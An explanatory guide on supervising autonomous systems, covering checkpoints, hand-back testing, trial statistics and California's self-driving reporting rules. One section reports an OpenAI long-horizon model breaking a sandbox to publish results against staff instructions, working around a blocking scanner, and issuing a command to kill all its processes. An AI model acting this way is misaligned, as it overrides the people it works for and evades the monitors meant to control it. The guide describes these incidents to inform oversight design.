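Whether an action can be undone depends on the safeguards around it. A deleted file can be restored if there is a tested backup. An email can be cancelled for an hour if the mail system waits that long before sending it. Delays and backups often take less work than approvals, and they still work when nobody is available to approve an action.

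A refused action should count as a reason to call a person. Many programs return an error and let the agent try something else. That suits a misspelt file name but not a locked payroll folder, because an agent that gets around the lock has changed the limits of its own task.

The rule on repeated failure follows from METR's results for GPT-5. If an agent fails some tasks every time, a tenth attempt at one of them only adds cost and gives the agent more chances to do damage.

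### Approving each step or reviewing at checkpoints

Requiring a person to approve every action is less cautious than it looks. If the wholesaler's agent took 500 actions in a night and each approval took ten seconds, a person would spend 83 minutes approving them, spread over the whole night. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8 per cent, only four of those actions would be irreversible. After approving 300 actions without a problem, the person is likely to approve the next one without reading it, as the clerk with 48 seconds per decision would.

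Users can also switch the requests off. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but experienced users often let it run without approval. A rule that requires too many approvals may therefore lead users to turn them all off, including those for the four actions that mattered.

Checkpoints take less of a person's time, and the half-life model gives a rough idea of how far apart to space them. Suppose an agent with a half-life of 16 hours takes on a 16-hour task. Suppose also that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each block of work and catches every failure, and that the agent then redoes only the blocks that failed.

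| Length of each block, in human time | Chance that a block succeeds | Average number of reviews | Total work, in human time | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 2 | 32 hours | 20 minutes |
| 4 hours | 84% | 4.8 | 19 hours | 48 minutes |
| 1 hour | 96% | 16.7 | 16.7 hours | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 99% | 64.7 | 16.2 hours | 10 hours 47 minutes |

Four-hour blocks remove most of the wasted work with less than half an hour of extra reviewing. Fifteen-minute blocks save very little more work but take longer than a working day to review. The example makes long blocks look better than they are, because a reviewer would need more than ten minutes to check sixteen hours of work and would miss more in it. It also assumes that a second attempt can succeed where the first failed.

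At each checkpoint, the wholesaler's manager should compare twenty new records with the old ones. If she reads only the agent's summary, she will approve it out of habit too.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It sells the agents, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, and its data don't compare accident rates under different kinds of supervision. The argument is still sound for routine actions but much weaker for irreversible ones, because a checkpoint can't recover a payment that has already been sent. The wholesaler should require approval for the few irreversible actions and review everything else in batches.

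Between checkpoints, an agent can take a series of actions that are each permitted but add up to something nobody would have approved.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

OpenAI ran into this problem with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when some of the company's staff used the model under monitoring.

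Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the sealed area in which they run code, and returned control to the user, although nobody had specified that they should. The new model was more persistent and often kept looking for a way to continue. Its improved ability to finish tasks therefore removed a safeguard that people had been relying on.

In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal message service. The public contest it was working on required entrants to submit their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry but could not undo the disclosure, because other contestants had already seen the idea and used it in their own entries.

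In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so. But the control examined one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
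- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, because forgetting them was part of the problem.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole run so far, and can pause the session and alert the user. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using, which did no damage because it timed out before it ran. A buyer should judge the severity of such an action by what would have happened if the command had worked, because judging it by the outcome makes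 it look minor.

OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had observed no serious circumvention in several weeks of use. Other agents exceeded their limits in 2026, and OpenAI paused some of its training that summer because of safety and security concerns.

Pausing was the right decision, and it was possible because few people were using the model and somebody was monitoring them. A company that had built its night shift around such an agent would have found switching it off much harder. Such a company should keep another way to get the work done, even if it is slower.

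Like any alarm, the monitor needs a threshold for when to interrupt. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. The company hasn't published how many unwanted actions the monitor misses or how many sessions it stops unnecessarily. Buyers considering a similar monitor should ask for both figures, measured on runs as long as those they plan to leave unattended.

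## Testing the specification and revising it in use

A supplier's test results come from the supplier's conditions. Before a buyer leaves a system unsupervised, she has to check whether it keeps to her specification with the staff and surroundings it will have. In the picking cell from the completed specification, for example, the arm works behind a fence for up to 3.5 hours between inspections, and one attendant answers calls from ten such cells.

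### Six tests of the system

The 2021 syllabus by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues suggests two checks for autonomy, which make a sensible start because both are quick to run.

Testers begin by giving the system a task outside its operating envelope. The arm may lift approved goods of up to 2 kg, so they put a 2.5 kg bag of rice in a bin. The cell passes if the arm leaves the bag alone and calls the attendant. It fails if the arm lifts the bag, even if the bag reaches the box undamaged, because the next overweight bag might be damaged.

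They then try to make the system call for help when it should manage alone. For the arm, they might bury an approved item under a crumpled bag. Strangers may also try to disrupt a system this way. In 2023 activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Stopping may be the right response to a cone on the hood, but the operator needs to know how easily a passer-by can stop the fleet.

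Neither testing a system outside its envelope nor testing whether it resists persuasion means much alone, because a system could do well on the first test by calling for help every minute and on the second by never calling.

The third test covers both sides of every threshold. If the arm must stop when suction is 20 per cent below normal, testers try 19 and 21 per cent. If the pressure sensor is accurate only to within 2 percentage points, the results will vary, and the buyer should set the trigger at 18 per cent so that the arm always stops by 20. Under the syllabus, testers also check whether a system returns control after a set time. If nobody has inspected the arm, it should still be working after 3 hours 29 minutes and have stopped by 3 hours 31.

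Conditions can cause problems in combination. Five conditions with four settings each (lighting, weight, packaging, speed and dust on the lens) give 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues report that most defects involve only a few conditions. They add that researchers haven't settled how rigorous such tests must be for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars.

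Testers can check how a robot arm handles low confidence by making a change whose effect they can predict. If the arm asks which of two similar bottles to pick, it should still ask when testers dim the lights. This test is useful because testers cannot set the arm's confidence directly to 19 or 21 per cent, and it works even though nobody knows what the confidence score should be.

For the fourth test, engineers inject faults. They unplug the camera, delay the network and make the scale read 100 grams too high. Freezing the camera's picture often reveals more than unplugging it, because the software still receives a picture that looks normal.

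Tests should also include false alarms from the system's own safety checks. In October 2021, a diagnostic safety check shut down the driving system of a moving Pony.ai test car, which hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds. According to the California State Assembly, the check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location.

The fifth test runs the cell at the busiest rate for the full unattended period, with nobody touching it. Seven half-hour runs can't replace this test if staff clean the lens or restart the software between them. The run should start in the worst condition that would pass inspection, such as with a slightly dusty lens. Afterwards, testers open a sample of the orders instead of relying on the arm's log.

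Finally, testers trigger a hand-back that nobody answers. The attendant leaves her desk, and the arm should put each unanswered order on the side conveyor until six are waiting, then stop. The supervisor should then get a call. Testers also need to try a late answer, where the attendant marks a place to grip just after the order has moved to the conveyor. The arm must not use that mark on the next order.

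The same tests suit the wholesaler's software agent, provided that it works on a copy of her database and can't reach real customers.

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | Leave one customer's address in a payroll folder that the agent may not open | The agent stops without looking for another way in, and the manager gets an alert |
| Persuasion | Add a note to one record claiming that a manager must approve every row | The agent carries on |
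| Both sides of a threshold | Put 4 badly formatted records in one batch and 5 in another | It calls the manager only about the batch with 5 |
| Injected fault | Make the new database report success without saving anything | The agent, or a program that checks its work, finds the missing records and calls the manager |
| Full period | Let it run at full speed for 4 hours | It stops for review on time, and a sample of its records matches the originals |
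| No answer | Ignore the request for a review | It finishes or undoes the current batch, then waits |

### Trying the handover on people who don't expect it

The people who take control need testing too. An attendant who has been told that the alarm will sound at 10.15 will already be watching the screen, so her response time does not include the time she would normally take to notice the alarm. Drivers in take-over experiments also responded faster with practice, so repeated announced drills make the results look even better.

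The attendant should agree to the trial and know which weeks it covers, but not when the calls will come. Testers can pick random times over several weeks of normal shifts and leave some shifts without a call, so she can't relax after the first one. They should include new staff and the person who covers lunch. Some calls should arrive while the attendant is already busy with another cell.

A jar in the wrong bin is a suitable trigger because it raises a real question and does no harm. To test surprise handovers in cars, testers need a simulator, or a closed track with a second driver who can intervene.

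Testers should record when the call started, when the person responded and whether the response was right. Ten prompt responses prove little, because they are compatible with a person being late for about a quarter of calls. To show with 95 per cent confidence that she answers at least 95 per cent of calls in time, testers need 59 calls without a late answer:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

### Sample acceptance criteria in the 2026 syllabus

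Version 2.0 of the syllabus gives sample acceptance criteria for human control. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues offer them as teaching examples, so it would be unfair to treat them as finished requirements. But they show how easily a criterion can combine a machine's response time with a person's.

| Example | Can engineers test it as written? | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor can take control of a drone within 0.5 seconds when it sends a distress signal after losing its GPS location | Only after deciding when the clock starts | If it starts at the signal, that someone can notice, understand and act in half a second |
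| A farm system notifies the farmer when a sensor's visual performance falls by more than 30 per cent, and deactivates above 50 per cent if he hasn't responded | Yes, once "visual performance" has a measure | That the farmer can act before the loss reaches 50 per cent |
| A production line can shut down within 0.5 seconds of a shutdown command after a robot leaves its safety zone | Yes | Nothing, because the clock starts at the command |
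| An engineer has 30 seconds to veto any "critical" action that a power-grid system proposes | The timer, yes | That the engineer is present and can judge the action in 30 seconds |

The drone criterion is too strict for a person if the half-second starts with the distress signal. Even the fastest average take-over time in the experiments on drivers was longer than that. Half a second is a reasonable limit for the equipment if it is measured from when the supervisor moves the controls. A better criterion would cover both the equipment and the supervisor. It might require the drone to respond to a command within 0.5 seconds and to stay level at a safe height for 30 seconds after the signal, while the supervisor works out what has happened.

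The farm criterion is the easiest to turn into a test. If a clean camera detects a test post from 40 metres, losing 30 per cent of that range leaves 28 metres, and losing 50 per cent leaves 20. Engineers can dirty the lens and test at distances shorter and longer than each of these.

The criterion has gaps, though. If the loss settles at 45 per cent and the farmer never answers, the system may run all day. If mud raises the loss from 10 to 60 per cent at once, he gets no time to respond. The criterion also doesn't cover what happens if he answers at 35 per cent and the camera then gets worse. Deactivation is a good fallback for a tractor in an empty field, but it is dangerous for the ventilation in a barn full of chickens.

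The shutdown criterion for the production line is testable, but engineers should time the shutdown until the robot stops moving, which can be after the power goes off. An arm moving at 2 metres a second could travel up to a metre in half a second.

Thirty seconds is long enough to press a veto button, but it may be too short to work out whether switching off one power line would overload another, especially if five proposals arrive together. The wording also treats silence as consent, so if the engineer has left the room, the system carries out the action and still meets the criterion. Acting without a reply may be right where waiting would cause a blackout, but the buyer should decide this deliberately for each kind of action. She should then test the engineers on a mixture of sound and harmful proposals, as she would any other overseer.

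None of these four examples includes a required success rate, although Dussa-Zieger and colleagues point out that criteria for AI often need to be statistical. Requiring a system to succeed "within 0.5 seconds in at least 999 cases out of 1,000" is far more demanding than requiring one successful demonstration.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose the chance of a missed hand-back is *p* each time a person is needed. The chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is so high that this chance is only 5 per cent, a run without a miss would be surprising, so testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the real rate is lower. For small values of *p*, this gives a simple upper bound:

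*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 hand-backs, testers need 3,000 triggered events without a miss, or more if a miss occurs.

| Missed hand-backs | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,750 |

They should choose one row before they start. If they extend the trial after each miss until the system passes, a bad system gets several chances to pass by luck. If engineers fix the cause of a miss, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested different software.

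At two minutes each, 3,000 events take 100 hours, which is practical for a picking cell. The events have to vary as much as real ones do, because 3,000 trials with the same jar in the same light would show only that the arm can handle that jar in that light.

The system's own log of calls can't replace triggered events, since a missed hand-back leaves no call in it.

The same calculation works for hours if the failure rate is constant. To show fewer than 1 missed hand-back per 1,000 hours, the cells have to run for a total of 3,000 hours without one. That takes one cell 125 days or ten cells 12.5 days. The 12.5-day test won't reveal a part that wears out after two months, and a software fault the ten cells share could appear in all of them at once.

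The natural unit for testing the unattended period is one complete run. The buyer needs 300 clean runs to show that fewer than 1 run in 100 ends with an unnoticed fault. At 3.5 hours each, these runs take 1,050 hours on one cell, or 105 hours on ten cells running in parallel.

### The miles needed to prove a car safe

Testing alone is impractical for very rare failures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that self-driving cars would need to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. It treated each mile as a trial and divided 3 by the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gave 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate safety on fatalities. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

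That is the easiest case because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths. If deaths occurred as often as they do with human drivers, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. The 127 million driverless miles that Waymo claimed by February 2026 are less than half of the 275 million needed in the easiest case.

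A supplier can shorten a trial by accepting a lower confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough, but a car whose true failure rate was exactly at the limit would have an even chance of passing. A buyer who is given a failure rate should therefore also ask for the confidence level.

Counting more common events also reduces the miles needed. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. He estimated that 100 cars could provide the evidence in a year by driving 10,000 miles each, but this again requires that none of them crash. Google's cars had been in 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles, though 7 were too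 minor to require a report to the state. Crash counts are also a poor guide to deaths if driverless cars crash differently from human drivers.

GlobalSpec's report on the 2016 study listed simulators, mathematical models, accelerated tests, scenario tests and pilot studies as ways to supplement road miles. For hand-backs, scenario tests are the most useful, because engineers can create the event instead of waiting for it. A robotaxi may drive for months without meeting a dark traffic signal, but a simulator can present a thousand in an afternoon. A simulation can miss faults if it is unrealistic. If simulated glass bus shelters are easy to detect, for example, the tests won't reveal the fault that made delivery robots hit real ones, so engineers should repeat a sample of the scenarios with real equipment.

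Under California's newer rules, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial use (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each stage requires a safety case and 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones.

By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles or so. American drivers had about one reported crash every 526,000 miles. The mileage requirement can expose frequent problems, but most of the evidence on rare ones has to come from the safety case.

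### What California's disengagement reports left out

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the self-driving mode after a detected failure, or when safety required it. Journalists and investors used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

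The total combines events with very different meanings:

| | A person was needed | Nobody was needed |
|---|---|---|
| The car called the driver | A correct hand-back | A needless hand-back |
| The driver took over without a call | A missed hand-back | A cautious driver |

Only the missed hand-backs are direct evidence that the car isn't ready to drive alone. The total doesn't include dangerous mistakes by the car that the driver doesn't react to.

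Suppose two companies' cars each make 10 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 miles. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, and they do so 50 times, including during all 10 mistakes. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 8 times. By luck, the other 2 mistakes don't cause a crash. The second company's takeover rate looks about six times better, although its cars are no better and its testing is more dangerous. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, called this pressure on test drivers an "odd incentive" in an interview with Claims Journal (2020).

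Companies also counted disengagements differently. According to *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, Apple reported every type of disengagement for half a year, including ordinary software warnings. It then counted only significant ones, and its numbers improved greatly. Even the regulator was inconsistent, as the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, which is broader than the rule's own definition.

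The reports also left out the most advanced cars' commercial driving, since they covered only test permits. Reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo had moved more of its driving into commercial service, according to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*. The total for the year to November 2025 was again above 9 million. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports were not designed to compare companies.

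The descriptions in the reports are more useful than the totals. HASS COE's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, uses the descriptions to classify the causes of problems. A buyer could do the same to find hand-back events missing from her list.

California dropped the reports in April 2026 because, in the words of California DMV, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report three other kinds of event, as well as crashes and miles driven:

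- A system failure that makes a test driver take over.
- An immobilisation, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
- During testing, hard braking on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

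These measures are better because they are more clearly defined and more closely linked to harm, but they also have gaps. On a strict reading, fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco power cut would count as immobilisations, because the other cars eventually drove on by themselves. It is also unclear whether a driver has responded to a "system failure" if he takes over because the car has misjudged a cyclist but no equipment has malfunctioned. If companies decide he hasn't, some missed hand-backs will go unrecorded.

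### What to log

For every call, the picking cell's log should record the cause, when the call began, when somebody responded, when they had control and what they did. It should include resets and calls answered remotely, however brief. It should also record the hours run, the number of picks, the software version and the staff on duty, because 40 calls could be good for a month but terrible for a morning.

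California's rules on immobilisations suggest further entries. According to the California State Assembly, companies must report how long the car stood still, what they tried before somebody moved it, whether it blocked emergency services or stood on rail tracks, and whether several cars stopped at once. The equivalent entries for a warehouse are whether the stopped robot blocked an aisle or a fire exit, and whether other robots stopped with it.

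Someone has to look for missed hand-backs in periods when nothing seemed to happen. If the attendant checks 60 randomly chosen orders a week for five weeks and finds no errors, the 3/*n* rule puts the error rate below 1 in 100. When an inspection reveals a fault, she should also estimate when it began, because the cost calculation for the unattended period depends on how long faults last.

### When to lengthen the unattended period

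A good record doesn't always justify a longer unsupervised period. The picking cell's limit depends on how soon a cracked suction cup tears, and 300 clean runs don't change that. To extend the period, the owner has to fit a sensor that detects cracks or find a cup that takes longer to tear once it cracks.

If the limit came from measured performance instead, she could try a longer one. Records of 3.5-hour runs don't cover the fifth hour, so somebody should watch the first 300 5-hour runs and step in only if there is danger. Ten cells doing two runs a day each would take 15 days to complete them. If no run ends with a fault that the cell failed to report, she can adopt the 5-hour limit and repeat the process before extending it again.

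Shortening the unsupervised period should be much easier than lengthening it, because an unnecessary check costs a few pounds. One failure to hand back control that could have hurt somebody is reason enough to return to the old period, or to stop, until engineers find the cause.

She can also restrict the system without switching it off. California's regulator could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit. Now it can also limit the company's fleet size and speed, restrict the areas, hours and weather in which its cars may drive, or require a person in the car. The company can ask the regulator to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. Similarly, the warehouse could run a cell it has doubts about only by day, or only with boxes of one size.

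### Changes that require new tests

The California DMV first proposed that companies report any "material" change to their safety case within 10 business days. It dropped the idea after objections that nobody could tell what was material and that reporting every change would be a burden. It kept a list of specific changes to driverless test permits that require a new description of the safety case. A company that wants to expand its driverless tests to a new area must first test there with a safety driver. A buyer should likewise specify in advance which changes require a new description of the safety case.

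| Change | Tests to repeat | Until the system passes |
|---|---|---|
| New software or a new model | All six, starting with recorded events | One cell runs the new version, with short unattended periods |
| New goods or packaging | Outside the envelope, persuasion and low confidence | Staff pick those goods by hand |
| A different suction cup or sensor | Its thresholds, injected faults and how much warning it gives | Staff inspect it more often |
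| A new site, or a season with different light or weather | Thresholds, low confidence and a full unattended period | Somebody watches |
| Fewer attendants, or different ones | Unexpected calls and calls that nobody answers | The old staffing stays |
| A longer unattended period | Full runs at the new length | The old period applies |

To test new software, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 recorded events. If the versions disagree on 40, people need to judge only those 40 to find out which is better. Agreement doesn't prove both versions right, because they probably share code and may share its faults. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues give the same warning about comparing systems that share software.

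Some systems change without their operators deciding it. A supplier may update the language model behind a software agent overnight, so the contract should require notice and the log should record the version. A system that learns as it works needs automatic tests after each change and should revert to the previous version if the results get worse. Such a system can learn to pass tests that are repeated, so testers should hold some test events back and replace them regularly.
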